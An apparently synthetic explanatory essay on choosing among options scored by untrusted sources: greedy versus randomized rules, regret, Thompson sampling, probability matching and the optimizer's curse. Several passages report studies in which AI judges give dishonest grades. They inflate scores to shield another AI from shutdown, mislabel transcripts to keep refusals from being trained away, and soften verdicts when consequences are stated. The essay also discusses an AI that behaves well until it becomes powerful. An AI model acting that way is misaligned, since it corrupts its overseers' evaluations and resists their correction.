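# Greedy and Randomized Choice When Value Estimates Come From Untrusted Sources

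## Choosing among options on other people's estimates

People and organizations often have to choose between options they cannot judge themselves, so they ask others what each option is worth and act on the answers. Investors ask analysts, editors ask referees, and software companies now ask AI models to grade the work of other AI models. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists study how to turn such estimates into a choice. The problem gets harder when some of the sources may be careless, self-interested or hostile.

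Suppose a hospital must pick one of three plans for moving its patient records to a new system. It asks two AI models and an outside consultant to score each plan from 0 to 10. The consultant, scorer 3 in the table, secretly takes a commission from plan C's supplier.

| Plan | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
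| C | 3 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The hospital sees every column except the last. If it picks the plan with the highest average score, it chooses C, the worst of the three. Without scorer 3, the averages would be 5.5, 7.5 and 4, and the hospital would choose B, the best. But it can't tell from the scores alone which scorer to drop, because two AI models that shared a bias against plan C could produce much the same table.

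AI scorers can also be dishonest. In one scenario from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), leading AI models each graded twenty answers from another AI system, which would be shut down if its score fell below a set threshold. The experimenters chose answers bad enough to fail. Some of the graders raised the score above the threshold, although nobody had told them to protect the other system. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes Google's Gemini 3 Pro inventing elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. A replication on five of the models, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found the same bias, but its samples were only large enough to confirm the direction of the effect, not its size. The bias was about as strong when a low score would get a human employee fired.

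### The basic terms

A *source* is a person, model or rater who supplies value estimates or advice. A *report* is the value that a source states for an option, and the *true value* is what the option is worth to the chooser. For example, Scorer 3's report for plan C is 10, but the true value is 3. A report can also differ from what the source believes. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) treats belief and report as separate numbers, so a forecaster can believe an event is 60% likely and report 90%.

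The *greedy rule*, or argmax, picks the option with the highest estimated value, which is plan C in the averages above. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) breaks the rule into two steps, estimating a model from past data and then taking the action that is optimal if the estimate is right. AI judging commonly works this way. In the standard scoring procedure described in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge scores the candidates and selects the one with the highest score.

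A *randomized rule* turns the estimates into probabilities and draws an option from them. A crude version takes the top option 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Softmax is a smoother one. If $s_i$ is the estimate for option $i$, softmax chooses that option with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\eta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta s_j}}$$

where the number $\eta$ sets how closely the choice follows the estimates. On the hospital's averages, $\eta = 0.1$ gives plans A, B and C chances of 30%, 33% and 37%, which is close to a blind draw. With $\eta = 1$ the chances are 9%, 24% and 67%, and with $\eta = 5$ plan C gets more than 99%, so the rule is greedy in all but name. Belmega, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Online Convex Optimization and No-Regret Learning*, call this formula the logit choice map. Multiplicative weights and EXP3, two learning algorithms for repeated choices, use the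 same exponential form with past payoffs in place of reports.

Repeated choices need a yardstick, and the usual one is *regret*: the payoff of the best single option in hindsight minus the payoff that the rule obtained. Over $T$ rounds, with $u_t(a)$ for the payoff of option $a$ in round $t$ and $a_t$ for the option taken,

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t).$$

Regret is the gap between what the best single option would have earned over all the rounds and what the chooser earned. If sticking with that option for ten rounds would have earned 70 and the chooser earned 55, the regret is 15, even though someone who switched options at the right moments might have earned 90. Researchers say a rule has "no regret" when its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

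How fast a chooser can learn depends on what it sees after each round. Under *full feedback* it sees every option's payoff, and under *bandit feedback* it sees only the payoff of the option it took. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives an example of each. An investor who buys one stock can look up how all the others did, while a news site that shows a visitor one headline learns only whether the visitor clicked on it. Feedback can also fall between the two, as when a shop sells a song at one price and can infer that the customer would also have paid less.

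The hospital is in the news site's position, since it will never find out how plan B would have gone. The chooser learns more when the sources are forecasters and the decision is whom to listen to. After an election, for example, the chooser can score every forecaster, including those it ignored. Computer scientists call this version *prediction with expert advice*. The options are the sources themselves, and regret compares the chooser's results with those of someone who followed the best single source throughout.

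### Two meanings of "probability matching"

The phrase "probability matching" has one meaning in psychology and another in decision theory, and confusing them makes a sensible rule look foolish.

In psychology, probability matching means guessing outcomes in proportion to their frequency. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the example of two buttons, one that pays off on 70% of trials and another that pays off on 30%. A person who matches presses the first button about 70% of the time and wins 58% of the time, less than the 70% they would win by always pressing it.

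In decision theory, probability matching means choosing each option with the probability that it is the best one. William Thompson proposed the rule in 1933 for clinical trials. As *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) explains, he used the results so far to calculate the probability that treatment 2 was better, and proposed giving the next patient treatment 2 with that probability. If the probability is 80%, the next patient has an 80% chance of getting treatment 2.

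These rules lead to entirely different choices on the two buttons. Someone who knows the payoff rates knows which button is best, so under Thompson's rule they press that button every time. The rule randomizes only while the chooser is unsure which option is best. Russo and colleagues give an example with three actions that either succeed or fail. The chooser has tried action 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, action 2 a thousand times with 400, and action 3 five times with two. Under the greedy rule, the chooser takes action 1 and will probably keep taking it forever. Under Thompson's rule, the chooser takes action 1 with probability 0.82, action 2 almost never, and action 3 with probability 0.18, because five tries leave a real chance that action 3 is the best.

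The usual way to do this is *Thompson sampling*, in which the chooser draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs and takes the action that is best under that hypothesis. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) explains that the method is called "probability matching" because the chance of taking an action matches the current probability that the action is optimal. Papers use the phrase differently. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) distinguishes the method from the psychologists' concept and uses only "Thompson sampling". *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) classes Thompson sampling as a form of probability matching, but warns that the chooser does not know the probabilities in this case.

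With untrusted sources, much of the uncertainty is about the sources. Suppose the hospital thinks it 70% likely that scorer 3 is lying, and would rate plan B best if scorer 3 is lying and plan C best otherwise. Probability matching then picks B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. Softmax with $\eta = 1$ still gives C a 67% chance, because its formula uses only the averages and not the hospital's suspicion. A greedy hospital could also account for its suspicion, by giving the three-scorer averages weight 0.3 and the averages without scorer 3 weight 0.7. Plan B would then score 6.75 and plan C 4.6, so the hospital would pick B every time.

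### Noisy, strategic and hostile sources

A *noisy* source tries to get the answer right and sometimes fails. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) treats AI judges as imperfect annotators who pass some bad work and fail some good work at rates a statistician can build into the analysis. Noise can be biased. For instance, an AI judge may favour whichever answer comes first, and averaging many judges with the same bias won't remove it. But a noisy source's errors don't depend on how anyone will use its report.

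A *strategic* source reports whatever serves its own interest. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) studies experts who misstate their beliefs to gain influence over a learning algorithm. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) gives the example of FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site that weighted pollsters by their past performance. A pollster that wants to rank higher may do better by gambling on more extreme numbers than it believes.

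There is now good evidence that some AI judges change their reports according to the consequences. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave judges transcripts in which an AI model refuses an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant". One version of the prompt added that transcripts with that label would be used as negative examples in training, to discourage such refusals in future models. Under that prompt, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview returned the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. On the same transcripts, the rate was 16.7% when the penalty was attached to the label "compliant" instead, and 27.8% when the prompt stated no consequence. This judge is therefore both noisy and strategic. It makes a fair number of mistakes with no stated consequence, often by stretching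 the meaning of "comply", and far more when the truthful label would train away the refusals.

The comparison with other companies' models is much weaker evidence. GPT-5.5 mislabelled only 11.1% of the time under the first prompt, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important. Other models might mislabel more often on different issues.

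Some shifts in estimates are neither random noise nor clearly strategic. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges grade the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, and varied one sentence about what the verdicts would lead to. In 58 of 72 comparisons with the neutral prompt, the judges became more lenient or did not change. In the largest shift, the share of borderline-harmful responses that one judge marked unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search of that judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences. This shift came when the judge was told that high scores would release the model to millions of users, which ought to make a careful judge stricter. The judge therefore doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal, and Gupta and colleagues suspect a trained habit of avoiding conflict. Whatever the cause, a chooser can't rely on error rates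 measured when nothing is at stake to predict a judge's errors once its verdicts have consequences.

A *hostile* source wants the chooser to do badly or to take one particular bad option. The hospital's consultant counts as hostile, though he bears the hospital no ill will, because he wants it to choose plan C, which is a bad option. In practice, hostile sources differ from strategic ones in what the chooser can offer them. A pollster who wants a high ranking depends on the chooser for it, so the chooser can try to design a ranking that rewards honesty. The hospital can't use the consultant's commission in the same way, because the commission comes from somewhere else.

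### What the adversary controls

A source's motives matter less than what it can control. Much of the theory uses the word "adversary", often to mean a worst case more than a person. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) describes the adversarial setting as making "almost no assumptions" about where the losses come from. An adversary may control the true payoffs, the reports before the choice, or the feedback after it.

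An adversary may control the true payoffs. For example, a radio transmitter picks a channel in each time slot, and a jammer who has worked out its rule blocks the channel it is about to use. The message is lost even though nobody has lied to the transmitter. Belmega and colleagues compare this to gambling in a rigged casino, where the house can know the player's rule and even the player's probabilities. Randomizing helps as long as the house does not know how the random draw will come out.

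The consultant reports that plan C is worth 10, but it is worth 3. This lie can change which plan a hospital chooses, but it doesn't change what any plan is worth or the record of how the chosen plan turned out. A hospital that adopts plan C will find out that it is worth 3.

A website recommends articles and learns from clicks, some of which come from malicious users. Its click records are therefore an inaccurate measure of how well it serves its genuine readers. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to motivate a model in which the learner suffers the true losses but sees only altered ones.

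A guarantee against one of these adversaries does not imply a guarantee against the others. For example, suppose a rule with a proven no-regret guarantee against any sequence of payoffs chooses between two options that truly pay 1 and 0 in each of 100 rounds. If someone swaps the two recorded payoffs every round, the rule learns to take the option that pays 0. Its regret is small by the recorded payoffs but close to 100 by the true ones.

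Dishonest reports also make the same guarantee useless if every source recommends plan C, because the guarantee is only that the rule will do nearly as well as the best source in hindsight. It also applies only over a sequence of rounds, so it doesn't help if the hospital chooses only once.

It fails in the other direction too. Amir and colleagues' bound for altered feedback assumes that the true losses come from one fixed distribution, so it does not cover a jammer who changes them at will. (Their algorithm, a version of multiplicative weights, can also handle the jammer, but under a separate and weaker bound.)

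Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, distinguishes two versions of regret. If someone corrupts an expert's prediction itself, the chooser who follows it suffers the corrupted loss, and regret should count that loss. If someone corrupts only what the chooser observes, regret should count the true losses. Ito also shows that the two versions differ by at most $2C$, where $C$ is the sum of the largest change in each round, so the distinction matters little when $C$ is small. If $C$ is 5, a guarantee on one version also holds for the other with at most 10 added. In the example with the swapped record, $C$ is 100, and the resulting addition of up to 200 is more than the chooser could possibly lose.

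Timing also matters, because randomizing works only against someone who must commit before the draw. A lying source reports before the draw, so it cannot tailor its reports to the outcome. Someone who falsifies feedback acts after the choice and may know which option the chooser took. Ito therefore separates attackers who know only the chooser's probabilities from "targeted" ones, who also see the option drawn. The standard step of equating the chooser's expected loss with the average loss under those probabilities can fail against a targeted attacker.

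## The argument for always taking the highest expected value

Randomizing can protect a chooser from someone who would otherwise predict its choice. When nobody is predicting the choice, randomizing does no better on average than taking the option with the highest expected value, and it usually does worse.

1. Given everything the chooser believes, each option $i$ has an expected value $v_i$.
2. A rule that picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$ has expected value $\sum_i p_i v_i$, which is a weighted average of the options' expected values.
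3. A weighted average can't be larger than the largest number in it.
4. The chooser wants the highest expected value it can get.

So the chooser should take the option with the highest expected value. If several options tie, choosing among them at random neither helps nor hurts.

After allowing for its suspicion of scorer 3, the hospital valued plan B at 6.75 and plan C at 4.6. Probability matching therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 6.75 + 0.3 × 4.6, or about 6.1, which is about 0.65 points less than picking B.

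The same arithmetic applies to the two buttons that pay off 70% and 30% of the time. Someone who presses the better button on a share $q$ of trials wins with probability $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$. The success rate therefore rises with $q$, from 58% for matching ($q = 0.7$) to 70% for always pressing the better button ($q = 1$). Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, point out that matching also violates stochastic dominance, a weaker rule that requires choosing, between two gambles for the same prize, the one more likely to win it. Caution therefore doesn't justify matching, because even a very cautious person prefers a 70% chance of a dollar to a 30% chance of the same dollar.

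### Why people match anyway

Many people do match. Koehler and James set out ten pairs of cups, each with one green cup and one red cup, and hid a dollar coin under one cup in each pair. They chose the cup by rolling a ten-sided die with seven green faces and three red ones. The two most common responses were to guess green seven times and to guess green ten times. The experimenters then described both strategies and asked which would earn more. Over 40% of the people who had just matched said the other strategy would. Fewer people matched when they compared the strategies before playing.

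One explanation is that people hear "70% green", expect seven greens in ten, and so guess green seven times in ten. In *Banking on a Bad Bet*, Koehler and James tested this by making it harder to think about the sequence as a whole. Some participants played one 70/30 game ten times, while others played ten different games with the same odds, such as spinning a wheel or drawing a ball. In the first group, 38% matched the odds exactly, compared with only 3% in the second. The share who always guessed the more likely outcome was 44% in the first group and 70% in the second.

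Another explanation is that people are looking for a pattern. If the colours followed one, someone who had found it would guess green 70% of the time and always be right. Gaissmaier and Schooler found that matchers were better than maximizers at spotting a real pattern when one appeared later in the task. But in an earlier experiment by Koehler and James, some participants saw only the totals from past draws and gave only a total number of guesses for each colour. They had no sequence to search, yet they matched as much as everyone else. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* instead attributes most of the behaviour to people trying out the worse option and giving too much weight to recent results.

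Practice reduces matching, though slowly. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy told participants after every 50 trials how well they could have done with the best strategy. In a 300-trial experiment, 6 of 16 people eventually guessed the likelier outcome at least 50 times in a row, and in an 1,800-trial experiment 8 of 12 did. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, most people ended up maximizing with three options, but fewer did with two, and charging them money for mistakes made little difference. DiBerardino and Anderson (2025), in *Explaining Human Choices with Simple Vector Representations*, found that a blend of matching and maximizing fitted people's choices well in a hide-and-seek game. Matching is common, but many people drop it once they have seen the alternative or had enough practice, so its popularity is a poor argument for randomizing.

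### Reports are not expected values

The argument is about the chooser's own expected values, and a report is only evidence about those. It therefore supports picking plan B, which has the highest expected value once the hospital allows for a possible lie, rather than plan C, which has the highest raw average.

Allowing for lies may not require a precise estimate of how likely they are. Let $\pi$ be the probability that scorer 3 is lying. Plan B is worth 7.5 without scorer 3 and 5 with it, so its expected value is $5 + 2.5\pi$. Plan C's is $6 - 2\pi$. Plan B's is higher when $\pi$ is above about 22%. If the hospital is sure that $\pi$ is above that threshold, it can choose plan B without deciding whether $\pi$ is 40% or 90%.

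### Where the argument breaks down

The calculation holds each $v_i$ fixed while the probabilities $p_i$ change, but the values don't stay fixed when someone sets the payoffs by predicting the chooser. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the chooser's program, run on this same problem, takes the certain option, and pays 0 otherwise. A deterministic chooser that expects to take the certain option should conclude that the other option is worth 1, and switch. But if it expects to switch, the other option is worth 0 and it should switch back, so the rule of taking the option with the highest expected value gives no stable answer.

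Randomizing can raise the payoff in this problem, provided that the prediction comes from a separate run with its own random draws. If the chooser takes the risky option with probability $p$, that option is worth $1-p$, and the expected payoff is

$$p(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p}{2} - p^2.$$

The payoff is 0.5 when $p$ is 0 and 0.5625 when $p$ is 1/4. It is no longer a weighted average of fixed numbers, so a mixture can do better than both pure choices.

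Payoffs can also depend on what other choosers do. In *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)*, Alpern and Broom (2026) study searchers who race to a treasure, which the first to arrive share. They all see the same pointer, which is right with a known probability. Suppose 100 searchers face two paths and the pointer is right 70% of the time. If everyone follows it, each expects 0.7/100 of the treasure, but anyone who switched paths alone would expect 0.3 of it. If 70 follow the pointer and 30 don't, everyone expects 1% (0.7/70 for followers and 0.3/30 for the others), so nobody gains by switching. Alpern and Broom prove that as the number of searchers grows, the equilibrium probability of following the pointer approaches the probability that it is right. With few searchers, the equilibrium probability is a little higher. For example, it is about 0.70 for five searchers on four paths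 when the pointer is right two-thirds of the time.

This makes matching rational in a limited sense. When the other searchers are matching, both paths are worth the same to any one searcher, so that searcher could follow the pointer every time and do no worse. The mixture matters because all the searchers use the same rule. An investor following a popular analyst is in a similar position, since a good tip is worth less when thousands of others act on it. The hospital's position is different because plan B is worth the same however many hospitals choose it.

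The argument also leaves out what the chooser learns from its choices. In Russo and colleagues' example, a greedy chooser may never find out whether the action it has tried only five times is the best one. This problem disappears under full feedback, but under bandit feedback, trying an action also provides information that can improve later choices. A chooser could take that into account without randomizing, by calculating the expected total payoff of every plan for the whole sequence of choices and following the best one. The argument would then apply to plans instead of single choices. But the number of plans grows so quickly that this is seldom practical, and a randomized rule is a substitute that takes much less computation.

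Sources may also change their reports when they learn how the chooser will use them. The hospital can use the argument to decide what to do with the scores it has, but not to determine whether announcing a different rule in advance would have brought in more honest scores.

Finally, the chooser needs a probability for how its sources behave. The hospital can reason from "above 22%", but a chooser facing an unfamiliar source may not know even that much. It could assign 50% to reflect its ignorance, but *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* includes the objection that outcomes a mechanism makes equally likely, such as the faces of a fair die, differ from outcomes that only seem equally likely to someone who doesn't know the odds. The difference matters when a source is hostile, because nobody can control how a fair die lands, but a dishonest consultant can exploit a hospital that has no idea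 how honest consultants are.

### Yudkowsky and the weighted majority algorithm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, defended a strong version of the argument in a blog post. He holds that whenever a randomized method seems to beat a deterministic one, there is a catch. His test case was the *weighted majority algorithm*, which combines yes-or-no predictions from several experts and is related to multiplicative weights. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. The chooser picks the side with more total weight, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

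If there are $n$ experts and the best of them makes $m$ mistakes, this rule makes at most $2.41(m + \log_2 n)$ mistakes. A randomized version predicts yes with probability equal to the share of the weight on yes, and its expected number of mistakes is at most about $1.39m + 2\ln n$. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, the deterministic rule makes at most 57 mistakes and the randomized rule at most about 33 in expectation. The limits differ because of rounds in which slightly more than half the weight is on the wrong side, since the deterministic rule gets all of those rounds wrong and the randomized rule gets nearly half of them right.

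Yudkowsky didn't dispute the proofs, but he pointed out that the random draws can't add knowledge, because the chooser sees the same outcomes and updates the weights in the same way under both versions. The randomized version has a better limit because the worst case assumes that the environment can foresee a deterministic choice but not a random draw. The improvement would disappear if an adversary had a copy of the random numbers. Yudkowsky also warned that a tighter upper limit on mistakes doesn't imply fewer mistakes in practice. He predicted that the deterministic version would do better on ordinary problems, where nothing is working against the chooser, as long as some of the experts beat chance. He accepted randomizing in cases like rock-paper-scissors against a smarter opponent who knows your method.

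The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed with part of this. If you know how likely each possible input is, some deterministic method does at least as well on average as any randomized one. But people who design algorithms usually don't know that, so they study the worst case rather than guess. Aaronson gave the example of trying to find out which half of a string of $n$ bits contains the 1s, when exactly a quarter of the bits are 1s and they are all in the same half. For any deterministic order of checking, there is some string on which it needs $n/4 + 1$ checks. Checking positions at random finds a 1 after four checks on average, whatever the string. For 1,000 bits, that is an average of 4 checks, compared with a worst case of at least 251 for any deterministic order. Yudkowsky answered that once you know the probabilities you should work with them, and Aaronson replied that this was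 "an enormous 'once.'"

A bad case can arise without an adversary. Suppose one expert always bets on horse A, another always bets on horse B, and the two horses take turns winning. A chooser who follows the expert with more wins, and tosses a coin when they are tied, is right only 25% of the time, because the expert who is ahead always loses the next race. The randomized weighted majority rule is right about 42% of the time. Both do worse than tossing a coin every time, and someone who noticed the pattern would never lose. The example supports Aaronson's point that ordinary regularities can defeat a deterministic rule, but also Yudkowsky's point that thinking harder about the problem beats adding noise.

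I̶n̶ practice, much of the disagreement is about how often the exception applies.

It may often apply to a chooser with untrusted sources, because a hostile source that knows the rule can time its lies to do the most damage. Yudkowsky's prediction is more plausible when the sources are only noisy.

### The later exchange with Steinhardt

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues the other side in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014). He considers a gambler who sees other people's bets before placing his own. After a fairly small number of races, the gambler can be sure of having done almost as well as the best of the others, even if there are a billion of them and their results are correlated in complicated ways. This regret guarantee needs no assumption about how the races turn out. Steinhardt contrasts it with the Bayesian guarantee, under which the chooser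 does at least as well as with any other method if the data really came from his prior beliefs. He argues that this condition very rarely holds.

The regret guarantee is only useful if at least one of the people the gambler watches is good. Adding more people doesn't remove this condition, because the average shortfall per race grows with the number of people. It is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{(\ln n)/T}$ for $n$ people and $T$ races. To be certain of including a perfect forecaster for $T$ two-horse races, the gambler would need all $2^T$ possible sequences of bets, and then the average shortfall would not shrink as $T$ increases. The gambler still has to judge which sources are worth including, much as a Bayesian has to choose a prior.

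Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Bayesian reasoning is a standard for judging methods, not a box of tools, so a method that works should have a Bayesian explanation whether or not its inventor used one. He also asked how a regret guarantee would handle an AI that had always produced smiles by making people happy, but filled the universe with tiny smiley faces once it was powerful enough. The AI's good record would not protect against this, and the same problem arises with any source that is honest until the stakes are high enough. Regret guarantees assume a limit on how much the chooser can lose in one round, and they allow some bad rounds, so they offer little protection if a single bad round would be a disaster.

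Steinhardt suggested letting the AI ask its programmers for a small fixed penalty, such as 0.001, so that it would ask whenever it was seriously unsure, though he admitted this was only a sketch. He also argued that nobody can promise anything without assumptions, since moving a speck of dust might blow up the universe, and that a Bayesian merely gives such possibilities a low probability. Yudkowsky's own rough proposal also had the AI ask its programmers when it was unsure. Neither showed how a chooser could recognize a sudden betrayal from past results alone.

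### Is low regret the right goal?

Oesterheld and colleagues object to regret itself as a standard of rational choice. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of what the chooser will do. Let $p$ be the probability that the chooser takes option 1. Option 1 pays $1/4 + p/2$, and option 2 always pays $p/4$ more than option 1. The chooser's expected reward is then

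$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{p}{2} + \frac{p(1-p)}{4},$$

and its regret, the gap between this and what option 2 pays, is $p^2/4$.

| Probability of taking option 1 | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Always taking option 2 minimizes regret but gives a reward of 0.25, the lowest available, while always taking option 1 gives three times as much reward and the most regret. Regret compares the chooser's reward with the reward option 2 would have given under the same prediction. But if the chooser regularly took option 2, the prediction would change and both options would give smaller rewards.

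Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, and some hold that the chooser should take option 2 because it pays more than option 1 whatever the prediction was. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge the controversy and offer a variant in which both options always pay the same, $1/4 + p/2$. Every rule then has zero regret, even one that always takes option 2 and earns 0.25 when it could have earned 0.75, so the chooser can't use low regret to decide between rules.

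Oesterheld and colleagues also object that a regret standard can force a chooser to randomize. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a chooser who always takes the certain 1/2 has a regret of 1/2 in every round, because the other option would have paid 1. No deterministic rule can bring the average regret down to zero, but a randomized one can if its draws are independent of the payoffs. They concede that AI systems can almost always make such draws, but still find it odd for a theory of rational choice to depend on that.

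Their alternative charges sources for the rewards they predict. In each round, every hypothesis about what to do recommends an option and bids the reward it predicts, up to the amount of money in its account. The chooser follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that predicts too much loses money and soon can't outbid the others. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another trial. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a chooser using this method learns to take the certain 1/2 almost every time. That is less than the 0.5625 available to a chooser whose draws nobody can foresee. The guarantee also holds only in the long run and doesn't limit how long learning takes.

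The auction is greedy because the highest bid always wins, but it doesn't assume that reports are accurate. It can work only if the chooser sees the true reward after each round, so it would not help a hospital that chooses a records system once.

The objection to regret applies only when payoffs depend on how likely the chooser is to pick each option. Otherwise, the best option's total payoff is fixed, so any reduction in regret increases the chooser's reward by the same amount.

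## A single choice when the estimates cannot be checked

The hospital chooses its records system once, so it has no past results to check the scores against. The highest score tends to be an overestimate even when every source is honest.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten honest sources each score a different plan, and every plan is worth exactly 5 points. Each score has a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, so each source is right on average. But the highest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 points, which makes the top score about 6.54 on average. A hospital that picks the top-scoring plan and trusts its score will therefore overestimate the plan's value by about 1.54 points on average.

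Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. It doesn't depend on the plans being equal. Let $V_i$ be the report on option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Let $i^*$ be the option with the top report and $b$ the option that is really best. Then

$$E[V_{i^*}] \;\ge\; E[V_b] \;=\; \mu_b \;\ge\; E[\mu_{i^*}].$$

The top report is at least as high as the report on the best option. On average, that report equals the best option's true value, and no other option is worth more. So the top report is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the option the chooser picks based on it.

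The overestimate grows with the number of options. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) quotes figures of 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three equally good options and about 2 for thirty. The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ, as Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) shows for three options with evenly spaced true values.

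| Gap between true values | Average overestimate | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original article had put the overestimate at only 0.22 for a gap of 1, because of an error in the simulation.

An optimizer can choose well and still expect too much, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If all the reports are equally noisy, the option with the highest report is still the best bet, and the hospital only needs to expect less from it.

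The choice itself can change when some reports are noisier than others. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each report with what the chooser believed beforehand. If true values vary around a mean $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, and a report $V$ has error variance $\sigma^2$, then with normal distributions the corrected estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m).$$

Suppose records systems are typically worth about 5, with a standard deviation of 1. A careful source, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, reports 7 for one system. A careless source, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, reports 8 for another. The corrected estimates are 6.6 and 5.6, so the hospital should pick the first system, even though its reported value is lower.

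The correction needs figures for $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$, and one reader of Muehlhauser's post objected that it isn't obvious where to get them. This may not matter much in some settings. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, evaluated a correction of this kind at Meta and found that it removed more of the bias than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But a hospital buying one records system has less data than Meta for estimating the three figures.

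### When argmax loses to a coin toss

Without such a correction, argmax can do worse than ignoring the reports. Suppose one source reports option 1 at 0.6 with probability 0.8 and at 0 otherwise. Option 1's true value is 0.48, the average of these reports. Another source always reports option 2 at its true value of 0.55. Argmax then picks option 1 80% of the time and earns 0.494 on average, while a uniformly random choice earns 0.515.

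Argmax picks option 1 whenever its report is 0.6, so it earns

$$0.8 \times 0.48 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.494.$$

A coin toss between the two options has an expected value of 0.515, the average of 0.48 and 0.55. Argmax does worse because it depends only on which report is higher. Option 1 is usually better by 0.05 and occasionally worse by 0.55, but argmax weights both gaps equally.

In *Adaptive Weighted Averaging*, Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2026) found a rule that uses the reports and never does worse than a uniform random pick. They assume that reports lie between 0 and 1, are right on average, and have independent errors. For each option, the chooser tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the report. The chooser then picks at random among the options that came up heads, or among all the options if none did.

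With two options and reports $y_1$ and $y_2$, the chance of picking option 1 works out to $(1 + y_1 - y_2)/2$. Because this formula is linear, the errors cancel on average, and the overall chance of picking option 1 is $(1 + x_1 - x_2)/2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the true values. The better option therefore always has more than an even chance, and the expected payoff is

$$\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + \frac{(x_1 - x_2)^2}{2}.$$

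In the example this comes to 0.517, slightly better than the coin toss. With $n$ options, the gain over a uniform pick is at least $n/(n-1)$ times the variance of the true values. Bhaskara and colleagues also prove that no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some.

Softmax is one step of exponential weights. It starts with equal chances, multiplies each by $e^{\eta \times \text{report}}$, and rescales. Bhaskara and colleagues tested this method numerically, allowing unequal starting chances too. For every $\eta$, they found a case in which the step did worse than keeping the starting chances.

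Softmax can also fail when both options start with equal weight. Suppose option 1 is reported as 1 with probability 0.15 and as 0 otherwise, so it is worth 0.15, while option 2 is worth 0.1 and is always reported as 0.1. Softmax with $\eta = 5$ picks option 1, the better option, only 47% of the time. The probability of picking an option levels off as its reported lead grows, so the rare high reports for option 1 raise its average probability too little to offset the frequent low ones.

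The coin-tossing rule protects the chooser against doing worse than a uniform pick. For any other fixed set of probabilities, a variant of the rule gives the same protection, but Bhaskara and colleagues prove that no rule can give it for two different sets at once. Suppose a rule for choosing between two options must never do worse than picking option 1 with probability 0.5. If option 1 is very slightly better, the rule must pick it at least half the time, and if it is very slightly worse, at most half the time. A small change in the true values changes the rule's average behaviour only slightly, so when the options are equal it must pick option 1 exactly half the time. By the same argument, a rule that never does worse than picking option 1 with probability 0.7 must pick it exactly 70% of the time when the options are equal. The chooser must therefore decide in advance which set of probabilities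 it wants to do no worse than.

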